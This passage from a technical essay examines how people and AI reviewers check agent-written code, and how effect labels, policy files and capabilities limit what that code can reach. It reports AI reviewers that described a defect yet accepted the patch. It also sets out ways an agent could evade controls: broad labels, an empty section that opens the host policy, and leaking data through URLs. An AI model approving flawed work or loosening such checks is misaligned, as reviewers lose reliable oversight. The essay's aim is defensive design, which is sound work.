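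The diffs did not make up for the lost understanding. The seven agent users who accepted edits file by file averaged 78 per cent on the questions, against 62 per cent for the six who accepted edits just by sending the next prompt. The seven still scored below the chatbot users' average. They also tended to know more about web development beforehand than the six did, so their higher scores may not be due to careful reviewing.

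Agent users also understood their code better when it was shorter and had a smaller share of comments. This finding is only suggestive, because the study had just 27 agent users and no experimental control over the code. Still, designers who expect agents to write verbose code for people to review, as Aver's designer does, should test whether the extra text helps.

### Earlier experiments on human-written code, 2009 to 2022

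For counts of missed defects, we have to rely on studies of human-written code. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and more experienced developers were not reliably more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. Good and bad reviewers may therefore differ partly in how readily they report things, and measuring recall alone would not reveal this.

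Later experiments studied improper input validation, a vulnerability in which a program accepts data without checking that it can handle it safely. It resembles the missing check on negative amounts in the payment example. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) gave a code change with this vulnerability to 146 participants, most of whom had at least three years of professional experience. Participants found the vulnerability more easily when the code made a possible attack visible. Many who had missed it found it once the researchers warned them that the change contained a vulnerability, but 60 of the 146 still could not.

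The effect of the warning suggests that some reviewers could recognise the flaw but were not looking for it. A follow-up by Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), *Less is More*, tested this with 150 participants. The researchers estimated that asking reviewers to pay attention to security made them eight times as likely to find a vulnerability. A security checklist brought no significant further improvement, even when tailored to the vulnerabilities in the change.

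A language can also prompt reviewers to consider a particular question, for instance by putting `Http.get` in a function's signature. The result for the general request suggests this could help, but the result for the checklist is a reason to test it before relying on it.

Other researchers looked at what reviewers find in ordinary work. In *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009) found that about three quarters of the defects did not affect what the software visibly does and mainly made it harder to maintain. Beller and colleagues (2014) reported a similar ratio for open-source projects in *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects*, although Khojah and colleagues cite that study for a functional share of only 15 per cent. These figures count what reviewers found or changed, so they do not show that reviewers are bad at finding functional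 defects, although they are often taken to. There may have been few functional defects left to find after the programmer had tested the code.

Reading speed also matters. In *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, Kemerer and Paulk (2009) analysed two sets of programs (371 and 246) by people following a training method in which programmers review their own work. Code reviews caught more than half of the defects at 200 lines an hour or less. The quicker reader in the workload estimate for the company that doubled its output reads at that pace, and so might still miss a large share of the defects. Khojah and colleagues gave participants up to ten minutes for files of about 77 lines, which works out at 460 lines an hour or faster.

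### What carries over to generated code

The general findings probably carry over to agents' code. People miss defects that they are able to recognise, find more when they know what to look for and need time to read, whoever wrote the code. Agents' Python is not unusually advanced either. In *When is Generated Code Difficult to Comprehend?*, Temkulkiat, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues (2026) ran a tool over changes by the agents Copilot, Cursor and Devin that popular projects had accepted. The tool sorts language constructs into six levels of difficulty, from a plain `if` to features that few programmers ever use. Over 90 per cent of the constructs in the agents' code fell into the two easiest levels. In the 39 projects with changes by both agents and people, the easiest levels made up more than 88 per cent of the constructs in each group's code.

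This means reviewers rarely face unfamiliar syntax, but code with familiar syntax can still be hard to check. All five defects in the payment example are in fairly ordinary Python. The tool also examined only accepted changes, and reviewers may have rejected some of the more convoluted ones.

The numbers from the older experiments apply much less well to agent-written code. Kemerer and Paulk's programmers were reviewing programs they had written and presumably understood, whereas someone reviewing an agent's change did not write it and may not understand it. Edmundson and colleagues' developers knew that they were looking for vulnerabilities. Agent-written code also often lacks the signs of carelessness that reviewers could use to decide where to slow down.

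A different mix of defects would change the result even if reviewers were just as good. Suppose a reviewer finds 70 per cent of the defects that are visible in a line and 20 per cent of omissions. Overall recall is 60 per cent if four fifths of the defects are visible, but 30 per cent if four fifths are omissions. We therefore can't use the older figures without knowing how the defects in generated code differ from those in human-written code.

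### How defects in generated and human-written code differ

In the largest comparison, *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) collected 787,562 human-written functions in Python, Java and C. They gave three AI models each function's signature and written description and asked for an implementation. The models were GPT-3.5 (or gpt-oss-20B for C), DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder, all well behind the models that current agents use. Static analysers, which look for suspicious patterns without running the code, then counted the defects in the human and AI versions.

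The AI-written functions were about half as long as the human ones and had fewer branches. The most frequent findings also differed:

| Language | Human-written code | AI-written code |
|---|---|---|
| Python | Use of parts of an object that its author marked as internal | Inputs that the function never uses |
| Java | Overly complex control flow, objects created inside loops | Leftover debugging output, unused inputs, fields that should be constant |
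| C | Neighbouring inputs of the same type, which a caller could easily swap | The same, with more unused inputs |

In Python, the analyser reported about 27,000 unused inputs in the human functions, 33,000 in GPT-3.5's, 112,000 in DeepSeek-Coder's and 213,000 in Qwen's. An unused input may mean that the model left out whatever the input was for, and a compiler can easily report it. But the experiment probably raised the models' counts. The models had to use a fixed signature and could not see the project, so they may have lacked the information needed to use every input. An agent that can read the whole project would probably leave fewer inputs unused.

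The totals depend heavily on which rules the analysers apply. In human Python code, the rule about internal parts alone accounts for 202,259 of the 429,247 findings, and Improta and colleagues note that open-source developers often break it on purpose. With this rule included, human code has about 11.8 findings per 100 lines and GPT-3.5's has 9.5, so the AI-written code looks cleaner. Excluding the rule reverses the ranking, with 6.2 findings per 100 lines for human code and 9.2 for GPT-3.5's. The rule that produces the most findings in C is similarly doubtful, because it flags the input order that C's own standard functions use.

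Averages over several models can mislead in the same way. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025), an earlier version of the study, reports that the AI models produced on average 22,000 more defective Java functions than people did. In the 2026 figures, nearly all of this excess comes from DeepSeek-Coder. The human set has about 76,000 defective Java functions, while GPT-3.5 and Qwen average 69,000.

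The largest gap for review is that a static analyser mostly reports on code that is there. Improta and colleagues suggest that the AI-written functions are shorter because the models leave out error handling, unusual cases and input checks. If so, many of the omissions produce no finding, and shorter code may even look better by these counts. For the same reason, a general-purpose analyser would not report the missing check on negative amounts in the payment example. Cotroneo and colleagues also left out the part of their classification scheme that records how a defect is found, such as by inspection or testing, because nobody had reviewed or tested the functions. Even a perfect count would therefore not show which defects a human reviewer would catch.

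How human and model code compared on security depended on the programming language. The security analyser flagged 5.6 per cent of the human Python functions and 8.0 per cent of GPT-3.5's. In Java too, the models' code had more findings and more severe ones, but in C people wrote more of the severe memory errors. A language that rules out memory errors would remove a kind of defect on which people in this study did worse than the models.

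Newer models still produce defective code, though how much they have improved is unclear. Improta and colleagues also ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 600 tasks. The analysers reported defects in about two thirds of its answers and security problems in about one third. The researchers had picked these tasks from functions especially prone to such findings, so the rates are weak evidence about everyday code.

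These findings most plausibly mean that generated code has simpler defects and more omissions than human-written code. If that holds for current agents, reviewers probably find a smaller share of defects than the older experiments suggest, because omissions are harder to spot. The evidence is indirect, though, and an experiment that planted omissions in agent-written changes would test this much better than more defect counts from analysers.

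### AI reviewers on plausible but wrong patches

AI reviewers also miss many defects. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (November 2026), Shen, Zhang and Wang had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 agent-written patches for Django, a Python web framework. The researchers labelled 55 patches wrong and 35 correct. Most of the wrong patches passed a coding benchmark's original tests but failed stricter ones. The models could read the project and run code but could not see the stricter tests. Each model worked at three effort settings, which control how much it does before answering.

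| Share of wrong patches accepted | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 47% | 45% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 60% | 49% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 64% | 51% |

The models rejected between 6 and 20 per cent of the correct patches. Shen and colleagues calculate that one in six Django patches that pass the original tests is wrong. At that rate, 83 per cent of patches would be correct before review, and 91 per cent of those that Opus accepts at medium effort would be correct.

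Some of the accepted patches may not have been wrong in a way that mattered. A model that checked the labels judged that for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original request did not require the behaviour that the stricter test checks. It found a clear requirement in only six cases, of which Opus at medium effort accepted one. In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the reviewing model described the tested defect but still accepted the patch. Two of the three authors work for a company that makes this kind of review tool, though the results are unfavourable to such tools.

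Opus and Haiku tended to catch the same wrong patches, much as the two reviewers do when some defects are easy and others hard. Opus at medium effort rejected 29 of the wrong patches, and Haiku at high effort rejected 27. If their misses had been independent, they would have caught about 42 between them, but they caught 34. No people reviewed the same patches, so the experiment cannot show whether a human reviewer would have caught more.

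## Declaring side effects in function signatures

Human and AI reviewers both miss defects, and an effect system lets the compiler determine for them which side effects a function can have. This only helps if the person reading the declarations can learn something from them.

### How the compiler checks effects

A language has a limited set of primitive operations that reach outside the program, such as printing a line or fetching a web page. Its designers give each operation a label. In Aver, for instance, the operation `Http.get` carries a label of the same name. The compiler then checks each function in four steps:

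1. It goes through the function's body and collects the labels of the primitive operations there.
2. For every call to another function, it adds the labels in that function's signature. It doesn't need to look inside the other body, which it checks separately.
3. If part of the body runs under a handler (code that deals with an effect on the spot, as a `catch` block deals with an exception), it removes the handled label from that part and adds any effects of the handler itself.
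4. It compares the total with the function's own signature and rejects the function if the signature lacks a label.

Aver's error message for a missing label says that `greet` calls `Console.print` without declaring the effect, and suggests adding `! [Console.print]`.

We can write the same steps in symbols. Let D(g) be the set of labels that the signature of `g` declares, and E(x) the effects of a piece of code x:

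```
E(g(a))             = E(a) ∪ D(g)
E(handle x with h)  = (E(x) − handled(h)) ∪ E(h)
accept f only if      E(body of f) ⊆ D(f)
```

Calling `g` on `a` has the effects of evaluating `a` plus any effects that `g` declares. The last rule allows a function to declare effects that its body never has.

Much of the theory comes from Koka, a research language from Microsoft. Leijen (2013), in *Koka*, writes the rule for calls like this:

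```
Γ ⊢ e1 : τ2 → ε τ | ε        Γ ⊢ e2 : τ2 | ε
--------------------------------------------
            Γ ⊢ e1 e2 : τ | ε
```

Γ records the types of the variables in scope, and the part after each bar is an effect. If `e1` is a function from type τ2 to type τ with effect ε, and `e2` is an input of type τ2, then calling `e1` with `e2` gives a result of type τ with effect ε. The rule requires the same ε everywhere, but code with fewer effects still satisfies it because Koka's other rules allow extra effects to be added to its type.

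Throwing an exception is also an effect in Koka, with the label `exn`. Slightly simplified, the type of `catch` is:

```
catch : (() -> <exn | e> a,  exception -> e a) -> e a
```

`catch` takes an action that may throw and may have other effects `e`, and a function that handles the exception. The whole call has only the effects `e`. If the handler can itself throw, `e` includes `exn`, so an author can't remove the `exn` label by adding a handler that might also throw.

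Leijen proves that a Koka expression without the `exn` label never throws an unhandled exception, and that one without `div`, the label for code that might run forever, always finishes. The proofs cover a small core of the language but not its compiler. The paper's 2013 edition opens with a note that an earlier version contained a wrong lemma and mistakes in several proofs, so the theory behind an effect system deserves some of the same caution as the rest of its trusted base.

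Leaving out effects that never matter to a caller keeps signatures short. Leijen gives the example of a Koka function that computes Fibonacci numbers by updating two variables. Because code outside the function cannot access those variables, Koka treats the function as having no effects. *Prism*, which Diehl calls a toy language, likewise gives a function containing a `while` loop the type `Int -> Int`, with no effects listed.

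### One new call and three changed signatures

Suppose a shop's program prints quotes in foreign currencies. `printQuote` calls `quote`, which calls `rate`, and `rate` returns a fixed number. An agent then changes `rate` to fetch the number from the web. In Aver's syntax, the signatures change as follows:

```diff
 fn rate(currency: String) -> Result<String, String>
+    ! [Http.get]

 fn quote(item: String, currency: String) -> Result<String, String>
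+    ! [Http.get]

 fn printQuote(item: String, currency: String) -> Unit
-    ! [Console.print]
+    ! [Console.print, Http.get]
```

The agent has changed only the body of `rate`. But once `rate` declares `Http.get`, the compiler rejects `quote` until `quote` declares it too, then does the same with `printQuote`, and so on up to the function that starts the program. The language Verse has a similar rule, which is presented as a guarantee that intermediate functions can't hide an effect.

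In Python, the diff would show the new request inside `rate`, and the reviewer would have to search for the callers. Here the signatures show that printing a quote now depends on the network, so it may be slow or fail. The reviewer might reasonably ask the agent to fetch the rate once a day instead.

Unchanged signatures are informative too. If a change touches thirty functions and adds an effect label to two of them, the reviewer knows that the other twenty-eight have gained no new kind of access. They still have to read all thirty, but they can look for data leaks in the two and concentrate on calculation mistakes in the rest. This is a good reason to read the changed signatures first, though nobody seems to have tested whether doing so helps people find more defects.

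Aver's `aver context` command prints a program's public signatures and effects without the function bodies. A reviewer could run it on the old and new versions and compare the output. By default, the command limits its output to ten kilobytes and omits whatever it ranks as less important, so the reviewer would have to lift that limit first.

### Written or inferred effects

Koka programmers don't have to write effects, because the compiler infers them. In Leijen's example, the compiler infers the type `int → total int` for a function that squares a number, where `total` means no effects. If someone adds a print statement, the inferred type becomes `int → io int` without anyone editing a signature.

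This is convenient for an author but unhelpful for a reviewer. Neither type appears in the source, so the diff would show only a new print statement. In the quote example, the two callers would no longer appear in the diff. A language that infers effects therefore needs a tool that puts them where reviewers will see them. The effect checker graded can infer annotations and write them out. For agent-written code, we would keep effects in the source and let the agent or a tool fill them in, since the main argument for leaving them out was the effort of typing them.

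A drawback of filling in labels automatically is that an agent will probably respond to a missing-label error by following the hint, and the code will then compile. The compiler checks that the signature matches the body but can't determine whether a quote should use the network. The label tells the reviewer about the side effect but doesn't stop the agent from adding it.

A limit can stop the agent only if the agent doesn't routinely update it. In Aver 0.14.2, a module can declare a list of effects, and the compiler rejects any function in the module that has an effect outside that list. The line `effects []` keeps the whole module pure, while a module with no `effects` line has no limit. Koka can do something similar with types. Leijen describes a function that sets up a web application from a server part and a client part, and its type lists the effects that each part may have. If the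 client part calls a function that only works on the server, the program doesn't compile.

An agent can also edit these limits, but a changed line at the top of a module is easier to notice than a label on each of forty functions. A team could also require separate approval for changes to that line.

### Broad and narrow labels

Aver accepts both `! [Http]`, which covers every kind of web request, and `! [Http.get]`, which covers only fetching. A function declared with the broad label can start making other kinds of request without a change to its signature. This saves edits, but a reviewer won't see from the signature that the function does more than before.

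A page on the future of AILANG, another language for AI systems, unintentionally shows how a broad effect label can hide a change. In its example, a function that reads a configuration file declares `IO,FS`, for input and output and the file system. One agent adds a step that writes a cache to disk, and a second agent is supposed to reject the change because of the new write. But the signature is `IO,FS` both before and after the change, and the check only compares the two sets of effects for equality. It would find no difference and move on to comparing behaviour. Reading and writing would need separate labels for the check to detect the new write.

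With narrow labels, the lists are longer and change more often. The function that starts a program inherits the effects of nearly everything below it, so its list tends to be long and uninformative. Labels are more useful on lower-level functions, which each do one job, so an unexpected label stands out.

How quickly the lists of effects grow depends on how the program is organised. Leijen reports that in a complete processor for Markdown, a simple text format, Koka inferred that almost all functions had no effects. Only a handful had any, for tasks such as reading input files. A Markdown processor suits this style unusually well because it turns text into other text. A program for a shop, which keeps checking stock and charging cards, will have effects in more places. Aver's documentation recommends organising all programs like the Markdown processor, with the decisions in pure functions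 and a thin layer of effects around them.

### Functions that take other functions

A function like `map`, which applies another function to every element of a list, has no fixed effects of its own. If the other function prints, then `map` prints. Effect systems usually deal with this through effect variables:

```
map : (list<a>, a -> e b) -> e list<b>
```

The variable `e` stands for the supplied function's effects, and the same `e` appears in the result. If the function is pure, `e` is empty. Without such variables, a designer would need one `map` for each combination of effects, or a single `map` that declares all of them and forces its callers to do the same.

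Signatures with effect variables can become hard to read. Leijen considers a function that takes two others, calls both and then throws an exception. Its effects are those of both functions plus `exn`. An earlier version of Koka expressed this as a list of constraints, which in his experience often became quite complex. The later version gives both functions one shared variable, and the signature fits on a line. Designers who expect people to review signatures should care about this difference, because reviewers can't learn anything from a signature they can't decipher.

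Reviewers also need to know what an empty effect list means, because this varies by language. In Ferrule, a function with no declared effects is pure. In Effekt, a function passed to a loop can have an empty effect set and still do things the user would notice, because the code that supplied the function is responsible for those effects. Effekt's *Effect Safety* documentation warns that such a function can't be assumed pure. Someone who reviews code in both languages could easily confuse the two.

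Aver avoids much of the difficulty by leaving out generics (functions that work for any type) and closures (functions that keep variables from where they were created). Aver's *Common Pushback* explains that closures can hide what they have captured and that abstraction leaves the reviewer with more to reconstruct. A function can still take another function as an input, and the type of that input includes its effects. Leaving out these features probably makes code more repetitive, which gives reviewers more to read.

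### The payment example under declarations and a policy file

The exchange-rate function in the payment example fetches a rate, posts the customer's account number to a second host (defect A) and copies the whole environment (defect B). Its signature in Aver might look like this:

```
fn fetchRate(account: String) -> Result<String, String>
    ! [Env.get, Http.get, Http.post]
```

A careful reviewer would probably stop at `Http.post`, since there is no obvious reason to post anything in order to look up a rate. With the broad label `Http`, that clue would be gone. It would also be gone if the agent had put the account number into the address of an ordinary fetch:

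```
Http.get("https://stats.example/log?account={account}")
```

The function now needs only `Env.get` and `Http.get`, the same effects as a correct version. If an agent added this line to a function that already declared `Http.get`, no signature would change, because the label doesn't specify where the request goes or what data it discloses.

The list of inputs can still alert a reviewer, for example when a function that looks up an exchange rate takes an account number. This check is less reliable in Python, where a function can also read an account number from a global variable. Aver has no mutable variables or closures, so a function can only send data that it receives as input, reads through a declared effect, computes, or takes from constants in the program. Reviewers should therefore read the inputs and the effects together.

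For destinations, Aver has the policy file, `aver.toml`. The shop could use this one, in which `pay.example` is the payment provider:

```toml
[effects.Http]
hosts = ["rates.example", "pay.example"]

[effects.Env]
keys = ["RATES_KEY", "PAY_KEY"]
```

With this policy, a request to `stats.example` fails whether the code posts or fetches, and the only settings the program can read are the two keys. But Aver checks the policy when the program runs, so a successful build doesn't show that the code respects it. If the request is in a branch that rarely runs, the first sign of trouble may be a customer's failed payment months later, though that is better than a leak.

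The policy also applies to the whole program. If another function in the shop sends page statistics to `stats.example`, that host has to be on the list, so `fetchRate` can use it too. For the same reason, `fetchRate` can read the payment key. To restrict one function to one host, the caller would have to pass it a capability that reaches only that host.

In version 0.9.2, Aver's *config.rs* allows every host if the policy file has no policy for web requests or if its list of hosts is empty. A section for `Http.get` replaces the general `Http` section instead of adding to it, so an agent could leave the strict list above untouched and permit fetching from anywhere by adding an empty `Http.get` section further down. Any change to the policy file therefore deserves a close look. So does the way the team deploys the program, because the compiler can either build the policy into the program or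 have the program load it at run time, in which case someone could alter it after the review.

Neither control helps with the other three defects. Accepting a negative amount (C) and rounding each price (D) are mistakes in a calculation. The double charge (E) has the same effect label as a single charge, and a set of labels does not record how often an operation happens. More broadly, *Common Pushback* acknowledges that Aver assumes a cooperative AI system and does not protect against wrong intent, whether the system's or the user's.

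### Running the same program against another world

If a program can only interact with the outside world through declared effects, the runtime can intercept every such operation and supply the result from another source. This is a central feature of Jacquard, where the same program can run against the real network, a scripted imitation, a recording, or a probability model of how servers usually behave.

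Programmers have long done something similar with dependency injection, in which a function receives its web client as an input so that a test can supply a fake. Jacquard's version is deliberately narrower and replaces only the points where the program interacts with the outside world. But it doesn't rely on the author to route each request through the replaceable part, whereas a Python function that receives a fake client can still import the real one.

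A reviewer could use this to watch the payment change run instead of only reading it. A scripted world that answers requests to `rates.example` and reports any others would reveal the request to the second host on the first run, however the code sent it. Scripts can also expose defects that no label does. If the script processes the payment, drops the confirmation and sends the customer's request again, the log will show two charges with nothing to mark the second as a repeat. Somebody still has to think of that scenario, but it is much easier to try when the language supports such scripts.

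Aver and Prism can both record a run and replay it later without the real network. Diehl's design treats the clock, random numbers and environment settings as effects, so a recording contains everything that could make two runs differ. After the code changes, a replay can show that the program now makes a request it didn't make before, but only on paths that the recorded run took. For example, replaying a recording of small orders would not reveal a leak that happens only on orders above 10,000 dollars.

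### Foreign code and effects with new names

A compiler can't work out the effects of code it doesn't compile, such as a C library or the functions built into a web browser, so someone has to label those effects by hand. Most of the browser functions that Koka can call have the label `dom`, which covers anything that code can do through the browser's interface to a page. A tool called graded looks up the effects of library functions such as `io.println` in a knowledge base. If an entry is wrong, every signature that depends on it is wrong too, and the compiler won't detect the error.

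Ferrule gives calls into foreign code a separate effect, `ffi`, which shows the reviewer where a program calls code the compiler can't check, but not what that code does. Aver has no package manager. According to its documentation, people use libraries mostly to avoid writing code, which matters less when an agent does the writing. This keeps much foreign code out of a program, but reviewers then have new code to read where the program might otherwise have used a popular library.

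In languages with general handlers, such as Prism, programmers can also define their own effects. An agent could define an effect called `Rates` and write a handler near the top of the program that fetches each requested rate from the web. Functions below the handler that request rates, directly or through other functions, would declare `Rates` but not the network effect. This may well be good design, since those functions don't depend on where the rate comes from. But a reviewer who wants to know whether the code uses the network has to find the handler or check the signatures of the functions above it, which do declare the network effect.

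### Java's checked exceptions

Java has already given effect declarations one very large trial. It requires a method that may throw certain exceptions, called checked exceptions, to list them after the word `throws`. A caller must either catch these exceptions or declare them too. This is the rule from the start of this section, with exceptions as the only effect and `catch` as the handler.

Java also shows how authors can satisfy such a rule without telling the reader anything:

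```java
String rate() throws Exception { ... }              // declares nearly everything
try { rate(); } catch (Exception e) { }             // discards the failure
try { rate(); } catch (Exception e) {
    throw new RuntimeException(e);                  // converts it to an unchecked exception
}
```

The Java compiler does not require methods to declare a `RuntimeException`, so programmers can avoid declaring a checked exception by converting it into one. The signature then no longer shows that the method can fail in that way. *Revisiting Exception Handling Practices with Exception Flow Analysis* (2017) cites an analysis of 656 Java libraries by Sena and colleagues, which confirmed that libraries document their runtime exceptions poorly.

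*Studying the Prevalence of Exception Handling Anti-Patterns* (2017) looked for 19 bad habits in the exception handling of 16 open-source projects. According to a summary in *Assessing Exception Handling Testing Practices in Open-Source Libraries* (2021), all 19 appeared across all the projects, but only five were prevalent. The five included catching the most general type of exception, catching more kinds than the handler was written for, and wrapping an exception in a new one in a way that destroys the original information. They did not include the empty handler, which is probably the best-known way to silence the compiler.

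The study is weaker evidence against checked exceptions than it looks, though people often cite habits like these as proof that the feature failed. Some of the 16 projects were in C#, which has no checked exceptions, so a C# programmer who catches everything isn't doing it to satisfy the compiler. Some of the bad handling in Java would presumably have happened without the rule too, and these figures don't show how much the rule added.

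Java's checked exceptions are only a partial precedent for effect declarations. In Java, an author can remove an exception from a method's signature by catching it and ignoring it. An author can't remove a network label this way and still send the request, because whichever handler sends it has the network effect itself. Broad declarations and escape hatches do carry over, so designers should concentrate on those.

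The usual reply to the Java experience is that programmers took these shortcuts because declarations were tedious, and that tedium doesn't deter agents. ploeh blog similarly argues that features too inconvenient for human programmers may still be useful for machine-written code. Tedium probably won't stop an agent from updating forty signatures, but the agent may still choose the broad declaration because that is the fastest way to get the program to compile, and the code it was trained on contains plenty of examples.

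Models can also have trouble writing code in a language that declares effects. On AILANG's own benchmarks, 67 per cent of the AILANG programs written by GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro compiled. Current models are much better at programming than these 2025 models, so the figure is probably out of date. It also doesn't show how many of the failures involved effects.

A designer can forbid overly broad declarations, though. The compiler already computes which effects a body has, so it can reject a signature that declares more, changing the rule from E ⊆ D to E = D. Aver partly does this, as `aver check` suggests a narrower label when a function doesn't need all of a broad one. Under the strict rule, every label would correspond to a call in the code. Human authors would find the rule infuriating, because deleting one request could mean editing every function above it in the call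 chain, but this objection is much weaker when agents make the edits. Published libraries would need an exemption, since their authors want room to change a function without breaking other people's programs.

None of this reduces the amount a reviewer has to read. If forty functions call `rate`, directly or through others, adding one network request to `rate` changes all forty signatures in nearly the same way, and a reviewer who scrolls past them could miss the one function that should never access the network. Review tools could help by showing the function where a new effect starts and collapsing the callers that inherit it, except where the effect enters a module that had none before.

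## Restricting what the code can reach

An effect label such as `Http.get` lets a function send requests to any host, and Aver's policy file allows the same hosts for every function in the program. Capabilities can set a separate limit for each function, because a function can reach only what its caller passes to it. In Python, this would be only a convention, and guaranteeing it takes several changes to the language.

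### Object capabilities

In an object-capability language, a program reaches files, connections and other outside resources through objects, and holding a reference to an object is the permission to use it. There is no ambient authority, so a function that receives no references to outside resources can compute but can't open a file. Code can't forge a reference, such as by converting a number into a memory address. It can get one only by creating a new object or copying a reference it can already reach. Other code can't access an object's private fields directly and can use the object only through its public methods.

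Under these rules, a reviewer can work out the most that a function could reach by following references from its inputs. Suppose the shop in the payment example has these objects:

```
rates    →  connection to rates.example, rate key
gateway  →  connection to pay.example, payment key
shop     →  rates, gateway, customer records
```

A function that receives only `rates` can reach the rate service and its key at most, while a function that receives `shop` can reach everything on the list. The general rule is:

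```
reach(f)  ⊆  everything that references lead to from f's inputs
             and from the object that f belongs to
```

This bound is deliberately pessimistic. If `rates` keeps the key in a private field and its only method returns a rate, then a function that receives `rates` can't read the key. A reviewer can confirm this by reading the code of `rates`. They can also find which functions could charge a customer by looking for those that can obtain `gateway` or `shop`.

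### Joe-E, a Java subset for security review

Mettler, Wagner and Close (2010), in *Joe-E*, made Java into such a language mainly by taking things away. Every Joe-E program is also a valid Java program and runs with the ordinary Java tools. A separate checker goes through each source file and rejects features that would prevent a reviewer from drawing conclusions locally:

| Removed or restricted | What a reviewer could not otherwise rule out |
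|---|---|
| Library calls that open files or connections by name | That any function at all uses them |
| Global variables that can change or lead to something that can | That distant parts of the program affect each other through them |
| Methods written in another language | Anything, since such code need not follow Java's rules |
| Reflection that ignores the word `private` | That other code reads or changes an object's private fields |
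| Exceptions that carry changeable objects | That a capability travels to a distant caller inside an exception |
| Custom clean-up code, `finally` blocks and handlers for severe errors | That code runs while an object is half built or half updated |

The library needed the most work. Joe-E programs can use only a "tamed" subset of it, from which the designers removed calls that give access without a capability. They also removed the method that returns a file's parent directory, because with it, a program given one file could have reached the whole disk.

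One Joe-E example is a log class whose only public method adds a line. A reviewer who reads this short class can conclude that no Joe-E code anywhere in the program can change or delete an entry. In ordinary Java, they would have to check every other file for code that bypasses the protection on the log's private field.

A method's inputs can also define its security policy. Mettler and colleagues describe an image decoder that takes an array of bytes and returns a bitmap. The checker confirms that the decoder holds no changeable data, so the decoder can't use the network or remember anything from one image to the next. The only harm it can do to other data is to return a wrong bitmap. A reviewer can learn all this from a few lines of interface, even if the decoder is thousands of lines long and comes from a stranger.

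The evidence that this helps reviewers comes from the designers' own experience. They built Waterken, a server that runs web applications whose developers don't trust each other, and found during a security review that tracing references let them concentrate on a small part of the code at a time. No experiment compared reviewers of Joe-E with reviewers of Java. Waterken has about 13,000 lines of Joe-E and 4,000 of unrestricted Java, so just under a quarter of it needs the same review as ordinary Java.

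### Effect labels and capabilities compared

Effect labels cover kinds of action and capabilities cover particular resources, but they also differ in who sets the limit and what a reader can learn from it:

| | Effect label | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Example | `! [Http.get]` | an input `rates` |
| Who sets the limit | The function's author, by declaring the label | The caller, by choosing what to pass |
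| What the signature shows | That the function may fetch from the web | That it may use this object |
| What the reader still has to find out | Where the requests go | What the object can do |

The last row shows a drawback of capabilities. `Http.get` means the same in every function, but a reader can learn little from `rates` without knowing what that type of object permits. Mettler and colleagues therefore want each type's documentation to state the most that an object of that type can give access to, and they want reviewers to check that the code stays within that limit.

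Nexus, another language for AI-generated code, bases its permissions on the capability tradition. According to Nexus' *Design*, language models are good at constructs whose meaning is visible where they appear but bad at those that depend on code elsewhere, and human review fails on these too. Its designers include ambient access among the constructs that depend on code elsewhere, so a Nexus function must declare `require { PermNet }` before it can use the network.

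Nexus also omits general effect handlers. In a language that has them, a handler elsewhere may resume the code that triggered an effect once, several times or not at all, so someone who reads `Logger.info(...)` can't tell what happens next. In Nexus, the same line calls an ordinary function supplied by the surrounding code. The call returns when the function finishes, unless it throws an exception. In exchange, programmers give up some flexible uses of handlers.

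This is a good argument against powerful handlers in code that people review, but not against effect declarations. Aver has effect declarations, and its readers don't have to guess whether a call returns. `PermNet` is closer to an effect label than to a capability in the sense used here, because it covers the network in general. The supplied handler is the part of Nexus that resembles an object capability, since it could contact just a single host. The designers offer no measurements to support their claim about where models and reviewers fail.

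### TACIT and capture sets

Joe-E was a tool for people who read code, but *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a system, TACIT, meant to guarantee certain things about an agent's code without anyone reading it. The agent submits a short program in Scala 3, which runs on the Java platform, instead of calling tools one at a time to read a file or contact a server. The program runs only if the compiler accepts it.

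The compiler keeps track of capabilities in types. Here are two small functions with the types that it infers:

```scala
(s: String) => printer.write(s)     // String ->{printer} Unit
(s: String) => s.toUpperCase        // String -> String
```

The part in braces is a capture set, which lists the capabilities that the function may use. (`Unit` means that it returns nothing useful.) The lower function has an empty set, so it is pure. A capture set is an upper limit, and a function with a smaller set is acceptable wherever a larger one is allowed:

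```
String -> Unit  <:  String ->{printer} Unit  <:  String ->{printer, rates} Unit  <:  String => Unit
```

The symbol `<:` means "can stand in for", and the double arrow at the end allows any capabilities at all.

Other values have capture sets too. In an example from SoftwareMill's *Understanding Capture Checking in Scala*, a function looks up a user and returns a `User^{network}`, so the user object may keep the network connection after the function has finished. A reviewer who sees this type can ask whether that is intentional, perhaps to load details later, or a mistake. An object with the plain type `User` would not keep the connection.

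TACIT uses pure functions to protect secrets. Sensitive data arrives in a wrapper called `Classified`, and the agent's code can process the content only by passing a function to the wrapper's `map` method, which accepts only pure ones:

```scala
secret.map(s => s.length)                     // accepted
secret.map(s => { printer.write(s); s })      // rejected by the compiler
```

The result of `map` is also classified. If the program prints it, the user sees the content on their own terminal, but the agent receives only `Classified(****)`. When a task needs a language model to read the secret, such as summarising a contract, the program can send it to a separate model that the user trusts. That model's answer comes back in the same wrapper.

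This lets a program hold both a secret and a network connection without being able to send the secret over the connection. A sandbox, such as a container that exposes only certain directories and hosts, can't enforce this because its limits apply to a whole process. Odersky and colleagues recommend using a sandbox as well, since it also protects against faults in the runtime.

Other capabilities in TACIT last only for a block of code:

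```scala
requestNetwork(Set("rates.example")) { ... }
```

Code inside the braces can contact `rates.example`, and the permission ends with the block. The compiler rejects a block that returns anything holding the connection, because the result's type would have to refer to a capability that doesn't exist outside the block. The library doesn't check whether a request goes to a permitted host until the program runs.

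### Safe mode and its trusted base

Ordinary Scala has features that would make the compiler lose track of a capability. Agents' programs therefore have to compile in safe mode, which imposes six restrictions:

1. No unchecked casts or pattern matches, with which a programmer can claim that a value has some type without proof.
2. No use of the module `caps.unsafe`, which contains escape hatches from capability tracking.
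3. No `@unchecked` annotations, which switch off particular compiler checks.
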